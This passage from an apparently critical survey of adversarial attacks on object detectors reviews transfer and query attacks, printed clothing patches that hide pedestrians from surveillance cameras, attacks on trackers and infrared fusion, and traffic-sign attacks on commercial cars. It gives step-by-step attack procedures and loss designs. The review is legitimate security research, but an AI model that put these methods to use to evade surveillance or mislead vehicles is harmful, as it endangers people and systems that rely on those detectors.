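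However, the transfer rate favours weak attacks because a small loss on the surrogate makes the denominator small. The next table gives the rates from DETR with ResNet-50 to Faster R-CNN and the mAP points that Faster R-CNN lost, calculated from the published figures. C&W searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

| Attack | COCO rate (%) | COCO points lost | KITTI rate (%) | KITTI points lost |
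|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.9 | 8.5 | 84.1 | 18.2 |
| Iterative (PGD) | 54.8 | 17.8 | 77.6 | 25.9 |
| C&W | 66.7 | 21.0 | 72.2 | 23.5 |

FGSM did the least damage to Faster R-CNN on both datasets, although it had the highest rates. The other two attacks also did considerable damage. Without an attack, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 55.3% on KITTI, and the iterative attack removed almost half of it.

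Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack for DETR that uses the losses at its intermediate decoder layers. On COCO, its transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was only 43.5%, compared with 87% to almost 100% for the other versions of DETR. Faster R-CNN has no decoder layers, so the extra loss terms probably fit the perturbation more closely to DETR.

DETR also has a convolutional backbone, and the Faster R-CNN in this test used ResNet-50, like two of the four DETR versions, so the test changed the detection algorithm but kept a similar backbone. The depth of the backbone seems to have mattered little, because attacks from the ResNet-101 versions transferred to Faster R-CNN about as well as those from the ResNet-50 versions. But the results don't show how well attacks would transfer to a detector with a transformer backbone. They also don't predict transfer to YOLO26, because the YOLO models in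 these experiments were all versions of YOLOv3, from 2018.

Attacks may transfer less well from transformers to convolutional detectors than in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues tested both directions on aerial images with two convolutional detectors and a transformer, AO2-DETR. Attacks made on the convolutional detectors removed 56% and 62% of AO2-DETR's mAP, while attacks made on AO2-DETR removed 38% and 39% of the convolutional detectors' mAP. The paper's COCO results may show the same pattern, but the row for attacks made on Deformable DETR seems to be printed in reverse order. It lists that model's mAP under its own attack as 38.6%, but the white-box results give 12.3%, which the row lists under Faster R-CNN. If the two values were swapped by mistake, attacks made on Deformable DETR removed only about 24% of Faster R-CNN's mAP, compared with 57% in the opposite direction.

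## Query experiments on object detectors

An attacker who can send images to a detector can see which boxes it still outputs after each attempt and build on the changes that helped. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) names gradient estimation and random search as the two common ways to use a model's scores. Most of the video attacks described earlier estimate gradients, but random search has worked much better on detectors.

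### Random search and Square Attack

Random search makes a random change to the image, queries the target, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used it against image classifiers. Their loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative value means that the model has mislabelled the image. The version for a per-pixel limit works as follows:

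1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel of each stripe, add or subtract ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε, again at random.
3. Query the target. Keep the square if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

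Suppose the correct class scores 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, so the loss is 0.50. If a square changes the scores to 0.65 and 0.22, the attacker keeps it because the loss falls to 0.43. If the next square raises the loss to 0.45, the attacker discards it. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, squares that cover 5% of the area measure 50 by 50 pixels. With 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area eight times, shrinking the squares to 3 by 3 pixels.

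On ImageNet, untargeted Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient. Square Attack also avoids the rounding problem of the video attack V-BAD. With ε = 8, a new square either leaves a pixel value unchanged or moves it by 16 levels, except for values near 0 or 255. Rounding doesn't erase a change this large, although compression may still alter it.

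### Turning a list of boxes into a loss

A classifier scores the same classes after every query, so the attacker can easily compare two outputs. A detector, however, may return five boxes for one image and seven for a slightly different one, usually with only one label and one score per box. A loss that tracks only the best box around an object would also miss the near-duplicate that non-maximum suppression (NMS) may keep in its place.

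Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, therefore built a loss from the whole list. They describe their attack as the first query attack on object detectors. The attacker compares each returned box with each labelled object of the same class. Each pair adds the following amount to the loss:

- the IoU of the box and the object, if the box's score is at least 0.90;
- λ × (the box's score − the highest score of another class), if its score is lower.

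The attacker tries to minimize the total loss, and λ balances the two cases. For example, in a picture of a dog and a cat, the dog's box has an IoU of 0.9 and a score of 0.96, and the cat's box has an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.93, so the loss is 1.7. Shifting the dog's box until its IoU is 0.7 lowers the loss to 1.5. If another change then reduces the cat's score to 0.80, with 0.10 for the runner-up class, and λ is 0.5, the cat's contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.35, and the total falls to 1.05. An object that the detector no longer lists adds nothing to the loss.

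This loss rewards the attacker for hiding, shifting or relabelling objects, but not for inventing them. It also seems to need more information than Liang and colleagues allow the attacker. They assume the target returns only the top score for each box, but the second case also uses the second-highest score.

### The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack

Square Attack works on object detectors without other changes if its loss is computed on the detector's list of detections. Liang and colleagues made three changes to suit it better to detection.

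The attacks restrict the search to areas that probably contain objects. White-box perturbations tend to concentrate on the outlines and other important points of objects, so changes to empty background are likely to waste queries. The attacker can find these areas with another detector, but in the reported experiments the boxes predicted by the target model were enough.

Liang and colleagues flip the sign of the perturbation in half of each square, which turns the square into two rectangles with opposite signs. They observed that a detector is more likely to split an object into several wrong boxes when neighbouring parts of the object have different noise.

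The third change is to try several squares in one query. The attacker starts with four and halves the number as the search proceeds. The squares also shrink. In a 640-by-480-pixel image, their sides measure 124 pixels at first and 22 after 2,000 queries.

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on the first 100 images of COCO's validation set, with ε = 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale (12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale) and a limit of 4,000 queries per image. They also adapted older attacks to use the same loss. The table gives each detector's mAP, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

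| Attack | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| NES | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| SignHunter | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement over gradient estimation comes from random search rather than from the three changes. The flip attack is clearly better than Square Attack only on Faster R-CNN and is slightly worse on FCOS, though it used somewhat fewer queries on all four detectors. Because the test used 100 images and the search is random, differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

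The size of the images makes the failure of NES less surprising. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, and 4,000 queries make 2,000 pairs. Even if the attacker used every pair for a single gradient estimate, that estimate would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the true gradient, according to the formula for random directions.

The attack stops early only if no returned box still matches a labelled object. The flip attack averaged 3,331 queries on Faster R-CNN, close to the limit. If the attacks that stopped early took 2,000 queries on average, they made up only a third of the total. Much of the fall in mAP may therefore come from images in which the detector still found some of the objects.

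#### How much the parallel search adds

Faster R-CNN's mAP was 0.28 after the attack with plain squares. Restricting the squares to the boxes lowered it to 0.26, and adding the flips lowered it to 0.24. Replacing the flips with several squares per query gave 0.22, and all three changes together gave 0.21.

By these figures, the parallel search helps more than the flips, but it ends early. The published schedule uses four squares for the first 20 queries, two until query 100, and one after that. Any benefit that isn't due to chance must therefore come from a better start.

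Liang and colleagues also derive an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(QP) instead of 1/√Q, where Q is the number of queries and P is the number of squares per query, so using four squares would halve the error. Their derivation treats the squares as separate samples that the attacker averages to estimate the gradient. The actual attack adds all the squares and then keeps or rejects them together, so it can lose a helpful square because a harmful one came with it.

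### Does querying do better than transfer?

Liang and colleagues compared the flip attack with three transfer methods that used Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Dispersion reduction makes the backbone's features more uniform. The other two attack the loss for box position, one with random resizing and the other with the translation method. Both techniques began as attacks on image classifiers. The table gives the mAP of three unseen detectors under attack.

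| Attack | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Dispersion reduction | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Random resizing | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Translation | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Flip attack, made by querying Faster R-CNN | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Flip attack, made by querying the target | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

In the published comparison, the flip attack's figures are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.27, which match the results for images perturbed by querying Faster R-CNN and then passed to the other detectors. None of the four methods queried the target, so the flip attack's lead can't be due to access to the target's outputs. The flip attack also had less access to Faster R-CNN than the other three methods, which used its gradients.

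The comparison's weakness is its choice of transfer methods. Ding, Chen and colleagues note in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* that feature-based attacks designed for classifiers don't do well when applied directly to detectors. The three methods also fitted the surrogate, Faster R-CNN, very closely. They left it with an mAP of 0.05 or less, compared with 0.21 for the flip attack.

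Attacks designed for detectors transfer much better. In the LGP tests described in the previous section, DAG and LGP perturbations made on Faster R-CNN did more damage to ATSS and FCOS than the flip attack did, even with queries to the target. The images, models and perturbations may have differed, so this isn't a proper ranking, but it casts doubt on the flip attack's advantage over transfer attacks.

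#### Why the query-made perturbations transferred

The flip attack's perturbations consist of large blocks, which may be why they transfer. Pixel-level patterns can cancel out when a detector resizes its input, but a block 22 pixels wide mostly survives. The translation method also makes a coarser pattern, through blurring, and it transferred best of the three gradient-based methods.

The results on YOLOv3 fit this explanation. Perturbations made by querying YOLOv3 itself reduced its mAP to 0.24, but those made by querying FCOS reduced it to 0.16. If the search had mainly found weaknesses specific to each detector, querying YOLOv3 directly should have lowered its mAP more. Liang and colleagues could have checked this with a control that used random blocks of the same size and strength and no queries.

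### Finding the pixels a detection depends on

The flip attack searches inside the target's boxes, on the assumption that the important pixels are there. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) tested this assumption and built an attack, BlackCAtt, on the result. BlackCAtt first looks for a minimal sufficient pixel set. These pixels still produce the detection when a neutral value replaces the rest of the image, and none can be removed from the set without losing the detection.

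A tool called ReX finds an approximate set of pixels by covering parts of the image, querying the detector and ranking the pixels by their contribution to the detection. In about 62% of 5,437 images tested on YOLOv11, the set extended outside the detector's box, though usually only a small part of it did. When YOLOv11's confidence was above 0.91, an average of 94% of the set was inside the box.

The pixels outside the box can still affect detection. In one picture of a cake, blurring only those pixels removed the detection, although the detector's confidence was initially only 0.273. In tests of single changes on YOLOv11, altering the part of the set inside the box removed 7.8% of detections, compared with 3.3% for the part outside. The successful changes outside the box covered about a third of the area.

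The full attack adds noise to the pixels outside the box, then to those inside, then to all of them. When an attempt works, the attacker reduces the noise and the number of pixels as far as possible. One version also uses a map of the regions least likely to produce a detection. Another picks 3 to 15 of the highest-ranked points and adds a smooth bump of noise around each.

#### What the improvements mean

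Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested BlackCAtt on COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. Their baseline was random noise in a band around the edge of the bounding box. They report that BlackCAtt did 2.7 times better than this baseline at removing a detection, 3.86 times better at changing its label and 5.75 times better at adding a false detection. These ratios come from success rates on YOLOv11 under a limit on the overall size of the change (L2). The table shows those rates and the rates under a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

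| Goal | Baseline, L2 limit (%) | BlackCAtt, L2 limit (%) | Baseline, LPIPS limit (%) | BlackCAtt, LPIPS limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 11.80 | 32.69 | 9.96 | 32.67 |
| Change label | 5.84 | 22.55 | 4.43 | 21.82 |
| Invent | 4.59 | 26.43 | 23.08 | 53.31 |

Even the best version of BlackCAtt fails to remove the only detection in about two thirds of the images. The ratios also depend on how one measures the change. Under the LPIPS limit, the advantage for inventing objects falls from 5.75 times to 2.3, while the advantage for changing labels rises to 4.9. Each BlackCAtt figure comes from whichever version did best, so no single version achieved all three reported ratios.

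Counting an invented object as a successful attack is also a lenient criterion. The published examples include false trucks with confidences of 0.31 and 0.35, which a system with a higher confidence threshold would ignore.

The larger problem is that the baseline, random noise around a box, makes little use of the target's outputs. Supplementary tests compare BlackCAtt with proper query attacks on YOLOv11, using images with several detections and a stricter L2 limit. Square Attack and BlackCAtt each removed a detection in 4.4% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for the flip attack. Square Attack added false detections slightly more often than BlackCAtt (17.3% against 15.3%), and all three attacks changed labels in fewer than 1% of attempts.

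BlackCAtt's advantage in the removal test was that it needed fewer queries, averaging 164 compared with 403 for Square Attack. These averages appear to cover only successful attacks, since more than 95% of attempts failed. A version of Square Attack that changed only the pixels ReX had identified succeeded in 4.2% of attempts with 110 queries. This is better evidence for the value of those pixels than the comparison with noise, because both versions of Square Attack use the same search method.

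However, BlackCAtt also has to query the detector to rank the pixels. In the main experiments, its two versions made about 470 and 219 calls, not counting those used for ranking. If the supplementary counts also leave out the ranking calls, the saving over Square Attack could disappear.

### Reinforcement learning

Square Attack uses each query result once, to accept or reject a change, whereas RIBA, the attack Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) present in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, keeps earlier results and learns from them. RIBA trains a small network, the critic, to predict how well a perturbation will work. A second component, the actor, proposes perturbations and uses the critic's predictions to improve them 120 times for every query to the target. Unlike some of the video attacks, RIBA involves no hidden training beforehand,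 because it starts afresh on each image.

Krone and colleagues tested RIBA only on image classifiers, where it did not consistently need fewer queries than Square Attack. On an image transformer, RIBA had a lower median (79 queries against 102) but a higher average (311 against 204). On the convolutional network Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower median and average, although RIBA averaged fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images for that network (2,069 against 2,779).

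RIBA's critic learns from a reward that compares the correct class's probability with the runner-up's. To attack a detector, RIBA would need a reward computed from the detector's list of boxes, and the critic would have to predict sudden changes in that reward as boxes appear and disappear. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) is the closest test on detectors. It uses a bandit algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to choose where to place a visible patch.

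## Physical trials, simulators and tests of commercial systems

The attacks in the last two sections feed an image file directly to the detector. Against a deployed system, the attacker usually controls only something in front of the camera, such as a shirt or a traffic sign, and can't slightly change every pixel. Most physical attacks therefore use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that covers part of an object. The patch can be any colour, so no ε limits the change to each pixel, but it must still affect the system's decision after it is printed, filmed and processed.

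### From a printed pattern to a decision

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can, and sunlight, shade and the camera's exposure change the colours again. Distance removes fine detail because the target spans fewer pixels. The surveillance camera that Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used for *AdvSerial* records frames 1,920 pixels wide, with a field of view of 87.6 degrees. A chest half a metre wide spans about 100 of those pixels at 5 metres and 17 at 30 metres. If the detector shrinks the frame to a width of 416 pixels, the chest spans about 22 pixels at 5 metres and fewer than 4 at 30 metres.

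A flat pattern looks narrower as it turns away from the camera, and at 60 degrees it appears half as wide. On clothing, the pattern also folds with the cloth, and arms cover parts of it. Video compression removes some of the detail. Attackers often allow for such changes by averaging the loss over many simulated views. The CW-EOT attack on deepfake detectors did this with small rotations and changes of scale.

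A video system also processes many frames of the same object. At 25 frames per second, someone who is in view for ten seconds appears in 250 frames. If an attack hides the person in each frame independently with 95% probability, the detector still reports them in about 12 frames. That is enough to set off an alarm that needs one detection, but almost certainly not one that needs five in a row. Real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, so the success rate per frame isn't enough to predict how the whole system will behave.

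Some systems combine sensors. A pattern that misleads an ordinary camera may be invisible to an infrared one, so the infrared image can help the system detect what the ordinary camera missed.

### Patches against pedestrian detectors

Huang and colleagues designed clothing patterns to hide people from cameras mounted above a street. They optimised the patterns on computer-rendered people in motion, and rewarded long runs of consecutive frames in which the detector missed the person. In their main tests, an attack succeeds if the detector reports no person with confidence above 0.5 in a box whose IoU with the true box is above 0.5.

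The table shows how often patterns made on one detector worked on another. D-DETR is a detection transformer.

| Surrogate | Target | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5 | YOLO-v2 | 87.05 |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81 to 29.90 |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16.19 to 61.90 |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74.10 to 74.67 |

Huang and colleagues attribute these differences to the detectors' designs. But attacks may have transferred better from D-DETR to YOLO than in the opposite direction only because these older YOLO models are easier to fool. In Li and colleagues' experiments on aerial images, perturbations transferred better from convolutional detectors to a transformer than the other way round, so evidently transformers aren't always the better source of attacks.

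The Faster R-CNN result conflicts with another part of the same study. In a comparison with earlier attacks, a pattern made on YOLO-v2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 76.62% to 79.24% of images at IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, compared with a maximum of 29.90% in the transfer test. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Nearly all the rates in both tests are multiples of 1/525. The study uses 525 real photographs elsewhere, so these tests may have used them instead of the 3,696 rendered images described in the set-up. With 525 images, sampling error is at most about ±4 points, which is far too small to explain the conflict.

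The comparison also included plain white, grey and random patterns as controls, which made Faster R-CNN miss 5.5% to 6.3% of people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the two tests used the same images, the weakest transferred pattern, at 3.81%, did no better than these controls. At a threshold of 0.9, even the white pattern counted as a successful attack on YOLO-v2 in 98.86% of images, because the detector's boxes rarely overlap the person that closely.

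Transfer within the YOLO family also has limits. When Huang and colleagues applied the YOLO-v2 pattern to three newer models, the small YOLO-v8 model still found 63.81% of people, YOLO-v10 found 67.05% and YOLO-v12 found 92.38%. YOLO-v12 uses attention, which may explain part of its resistance, but the models differ in other ways. Not needing non-maximum suppression gave YOLO-v10 little protection compared with YOLO-v8.

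#### Why another study reports much stronger transfer

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. Its attack, TriPatch, lowers the detector's confidence, moves its boxes away from people and interferes with NMS. Yan, Hu and colleagues tested it on eight detectors, using COCO and INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs.

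Their results are hard to interpret because the table's header and the accompanying text differ on which axis shows the surrogate. The next table gives both interpretations for patches made on YOLO models and tested on Faster R-CNN. The figures are mAP after the attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Reading | INRIA mAP left (%) | COCO mAP left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As the text describes it | 32.2 to 44.3 | 14.0 to 24.3 |
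| As the header describes it | 1.2 to 36.9 | 4.5 to 29.8 |

The text's version is more plausible than the header's. If the header were right, a patch made on YOLO-v2 would leave every detector with an mAP of at most 1.15% on INRIA, and most detectors would lose far more mAP to it than to patches made on themselves. The text swaps the axes, which would mean that YOLO-v2 is easy to fool and Faster R-CNN is hard to fool. Even on this reading, the YOLO patches removed more than half of Faster R-CNN's mAP.

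Part of the gap between the studies may come from how they measure success. Yan and colleagues treat the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer, so its mAP starts at 100%. If an uncertain detection then disappears for any reason, it counts as a loss. Even a plain patch covering part of a person can cause this, but the published comparisons don't include one, so they don't show how often it happens. Lower confidence can also reduce mAP if false boxes then rank above true ones, whereas Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when confidence falls to 0.5.

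The two studies also use different images. In the digital tests, Yan and colleagues overlay a flat patch on each person in a photograph, which avoids most of the folds and foreshortening of real clothing. Huang and colleagues designed clothing for steep camera angles. No experiment separates the effect of the images from the effect of the measure. The two conflicting Faster R-CNN results in *AdvSerial* differ by almost as much as the results of the two studies, so an error or an unreported difference in its transfer test could explain much of the disagreement.

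Yan and colleagues also compare TriPatch with five earlier attacks, but for that comparison they tested each TriPatch patch on the same detector used to produce it. TriPatch's lead over the earlier attacks therefore isn't evidence of better transfer. Yan and colleagues state that attacks were generally more effective on INRIA than on COCO, but their figures show the reverse, with an average mAP after the attacks of about 15.7% on INRIA and 9.7% on COCO.

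#### What happened in front of a real camera

Huang and colleagues filmed people in printed clothing indoors and outdoors, with the camera 3 or 5 metres above the ground. The next table shows how often the detector found the person during different movements. The earlier patterns are AdvTexture, AdvReal and NatPatch, which looks fairly natural.

| Movement | Plain clothing (%) | NatPatch (%) | AdvTexture (%) | AdvReal (%) | AdvSerial (%) |
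|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100 | 75.42 | 8.42 | 14.36 | 8.73 |
| Turning | 100 | 79.18 | 21.67 | 23.41 | 17.58 |
| Swinging arms | 100 | 88.65 | 61.34 | 52.18 | 29.27 |
| Walking | 100 | 85.34 | 53.28 | 57.35 | 35.63 |
| Running | 100 | 82.51 | 48.93 | 41.76 | 15.82 |
| Sneaking | 100 | 72.86 | 16.75 | 12.48 | 7.54 |

Printed patterns can clearly hide people from a detector. But Huang and colleagues made the AdvSerial pattern on YOLO-v5n, which also appears to be the detector in this test, so AdvSerial's results show physical robustness rather than transfer. The earlier patterns were the released versions, probably made for YOLO-v2. If so, the comparison gives AdvSerial an advantage, and AdvTexture's low detection rate for standing people is better evidence of physical transfer.

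Walking, the most common movement for a pedestrian, was the hardest to hide. If the 35.63% detection rate is per frame, a camera running at 25 frames per second would still detect a walking person about nine times a second. The test had only ten videos, and frames from the same video aren't independent, so the results are less precise than they appear in the table.

Success also depended on the viewing direction. Patterns for YOLO-v2 and YOLO-v3 worked from most directions but almost never from some angles behind the person. In simulation, AdvSerial succeeded nearly every time with the camera up to 60 degrees above the horizontal, but only about 57% of the time between 80 and 90 degrees, where the head and shoulders hide much of the torso.

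Physical tests need a baseline measured without the adversarial pattern, because weather alone can make a detector miss people. In simulated weather, the success rate of a pattern made on D-DETR rose from 45.8% in sunshine to 79.2% in fog. Without the pattern, the detector still missed 5.6% of people in sunshine and 26.4% in fog. The pattern therefore added about 40 percentage points in sunshine and 53 in fog, and the weather accounts for some of the rise in success.

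Yan and colleagues ran their measured physical trials at only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, distances they describe as typical of surveillance. Many surveillance cameras are much farther away, and Huang and colleagues ran trials at 5 to 30 metres. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, which gives a margin of error of about ±22 points for a success rate near 50%. Their description of the trials doesn't name the detector, so it's unclear whether they tested transfer.

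### When a tracker follows the detector

A tracker gives each object an identity and follows it from frame to frame. Many trackers link the boxes that a detector supplies, so they lose track of an object if the detector misses it in enough consecutive frames. Huang and colleagues tested four trackers, with these results.

| Tracker | Tracking failures, clean (%) | Tracking failures, attacked (%) | Longest loss, clean (frames) | Longest loss, attacked (frames) |
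|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 7.69 | 56.72 | 10 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8.46 | 89.46 | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.62 | 29.23 | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62 | 6.15 | 6 | 8 |

DeepSort and ByteTrack depend heavily on the detector's boxes, and both failed often. ByteTrack also uses low-confidence boxes to recover lost objects, but the attack apparently pushed confidence too low for this to help. QDTrack compares the appearance of many regions across frames and lost people for no longer than it did without the attack. SiamRPN++ searches each frame for something that resembles an initial picture of the target, so hiding the target from a detector had almost no effect. A surveillance system would still need to find each person first, and if it used a detector for this, the attack could prevent tracking from starting.

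The same study includes a test on Sparse4D-v3, which combines several cameras and earlier frames to locate objects in three dimensions. AdvSerial raised the failure rate from 36.01% without an attack to 65.84%, and lowered average precision from 59.97% to 51.91%. AdvTshirt, an earlier pattern, did almost as well, with a failure rate of 64.61%. Combining views and frames evidently doesn't remove the weakness, but average precision fell much less than the failure rate rose.

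Newer trackers merge detection and tracking into one transformer. For each object, they carry a learned vector called a track query (unrelated to an attacker's queries) from one frame to the next. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks this design in two ways. One attack creates persistent false tracks that use up the tracker's limited capacity. If the tracker has room for 50 tracks and a scene contains 30 people, 25 false tracks leave room for only 25 of the people. The other attack corrupts the stored vectors, so the tracker no longer recognises objects it was already following.

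Bouzidi and colleagues tested five trackers in which each frame's vectors depend on those of the previous frame, using two standard datasets of crowded scenes. The strongest attacks lowered HOTA, a score that combines detection and tracking accuracy, by about 30 points and increased mistaken changes of identity more than tenfold. The dependence between frames can make these errors last, whereas a tracker that links separate detections can recover more easily once the detector works again.

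These attacks use the tracker's own gradients, so an outside attacker would need its weights or a good surrogate. The physical version simulates sound or electromagnetic interference with the camera. Its settings come from earlier work on real sensors, but a simulation can't show whether an attacker could keep the interference precise enough over many frames of a real scene.

### Detectors that combine visible and infrared images

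Some detectors combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one to work at night or in fog. They normally rely on an object appearing in the same place in both images. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this with CamoShift, which adds a camouflaged patch to both images and moves the object slightly in the infrared one. The detector then combines evidence of the object from the ordinary image with evidence of the background from the infrared image.

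The table gives transfer results on DroneVehicle, a dataset of vehicles photographed from drones. An attack succeeds only if the detector detects nothing at either the original or the shifted position. C2Former and COMO have special components for combining the two images.

| Target | Attack made on COMO (%) | Attack made on C2Former (%) | Attack made on YOLOv8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Former | 86.96 | 91.26 | 90.61 |
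| YOLOv8 | 78.44 | 82.78 | 88.86 |
| COMO | 64.23 | 63.95 | 59.26 |

Changing the surrogate made little difference, and attacks built on YOLOv8 worked slightly better on C2Former than on YOLOv8 itself. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the detectors share a weakness. Their results support this, but the weakness may come more from the altered infrared image than from a pattern that transfers. CamoShift erases the object from the infrared image, fills the gap and pastes the object back elsewhere, which gives any detector conflicting evidence regardless of its internal features.

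A comparison with an earlier patch, CDUPatch, supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues generated both attacks using COMO. CamoShift outperformed CDUPatch by about 10 points on COMO, but by 27 on YOLOv8 and 30 on C2Former. In the ablation, adding the shift to the camouflaged patch raised the result on COMO from 44.2% to 60.2%. The ablation didn't test the shift alone, so it doesn't show how much the patch contributes once the object has moved.

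The attack by Zhu and colleagues includes a shift in the vehicle's position in the infrared image, which a printed patch can't produce. They intend the shift to represent timing differences between the two cameras when objects move, but they don't show that an attacker could produce the chosen shift on a real system. They estimated the patch's infrared appearance with a model trained on paired images and did not measure real materials. All their reported experiments use dataset images, and the surrogate and target models were trained on the same dataset. The results are stronger evidence that misaligned inputs are dangerous than that a physical attack would succeed.

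### A driving model in simulation

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a screen on the back of one vehicle could lead the self-driving car behind it to the wrong destination. Their framework, JackZebra, prepares several patches in advance, tracks how the following car moves and changes the displayed patch in response. The attack is meant to keep the car driving normally, so that a passenger may not notice the changed route.

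In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack brought the victim vehicle to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes (87%). The sampling error is about ±10 points and doesn't account for differences between the simulator and real roads. Sun and colleagues also used a small physical model car, which tests the screen and camera but not traffic, road speeds or the other systems in a full-sized vehicle.

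The JackZebra paper defines two kinds of attacker. One has the driving model's weights, or a similar model, and the other has to rely on transfer. Neither can see the model's internal output or planned route, but both can see how the car responds. If the car turns too little, the attacker knows the patch was too weak. By the definitions used for digital attacks, this feedback makes JackZebra closer to a query attack than to a pure transfer attack, even when the patches come from another model.

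Sun and colleagues tested two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP, and interpreted high success on both as evidence that the patches transfer. Success on both shows transfer only if patches made on one were used on the other. Even then, two driving models may share an image backbone, which would make transfer easier, as it did for deepfake detectors. A test on a model with a different backbone and different training data would be better evidence about an unknown commercial car than a high transfer rate between related models.

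### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The black-box attack used altered speed limit signs and worked consistently against a car's perception system under real driving conditions. The paper did not show how many other cars were vulnerable.

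Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, drawn from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they refer to the cars only as C1 to C4.

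The tested cars recognise stop signs, speed limit signs or both, and show the result to the driver. Wang and colleagues used printed patches to try to stop the cars from detecting the signs. They reproduced three earlier attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and generated patches for each using two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. With five combinations of car and sign, this gave 30 tests. They drove past each altered sign three times, in similar sunlight, on the roof of a parking structure.

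| Car and sign | Remembers the sign for 60 seconds | Successful tests out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | no | 0 |
| C2, stop | yes | 2 |
| C2, speed limit | yes | 0 |
| C3, speed limit | yes | 0 |
| C4, speed limit | yes | 0 |

Of the 30 tests, 28 failed on all three drives and two succeeded on all three. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign recognition. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the other used SIB with YOLOv5. Swapping the surrogates made both attacks fail. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

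The results in the original papers poorly predicted which attacks would work in these tests. RP2 had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but fooled C2. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its paper also reported success against an unnamed commercial car. In these tests, it failed on all 30 drives. Poor reproduction probably does not explain this failure, since the reproduced attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on its original surrogate, almost exactly the published rate.

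Three drives per test are too few to establish a success rate of 0% or 100%. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of tests, and one that works 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row equally often. Wang and colleagues say they can't calculate statistical significance for a single test because its results don't vary. An exact binomial confidence interval doesn't require variation, but it would be very wide with only three drives.

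They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales by five brands and assumes that one model represents the rest of its brand. The evidence is more limited than the figure suggests, because they tested only four cars, from four brands, and found one vulnerable function in one of them.

The low average may also understate the risk from a patient attacker, who can rent the model of car they want to fool and try several patches before choosing a real target. The repeated success against C2 matters more to this attacker than the 6.67% average, much as the best surrogate mattered more than the average in the deepfake tests. Testing on a rented car would mean the attack is no longer pure transfer, but the target car's operator would still get no advance warning.

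#### How a remembered sign changes the result

Wang and colleagues noticed that after C2 detected a stop sign, its display kept showing the sign until the car had passed it. To test whether the cars stored signs, they parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds and hid it for 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove past where the sign had been. C1 never retained the sign. C2, C3 and C4 retained it every time, apparently storing it with its location and clearing it only after passing that spot.

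This makes a sign harder to hide, because one brief detection is enough for the car to remember it. Suppose an approach has m moments at which the car could store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. If the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign is

P(hide) = xᵐ.

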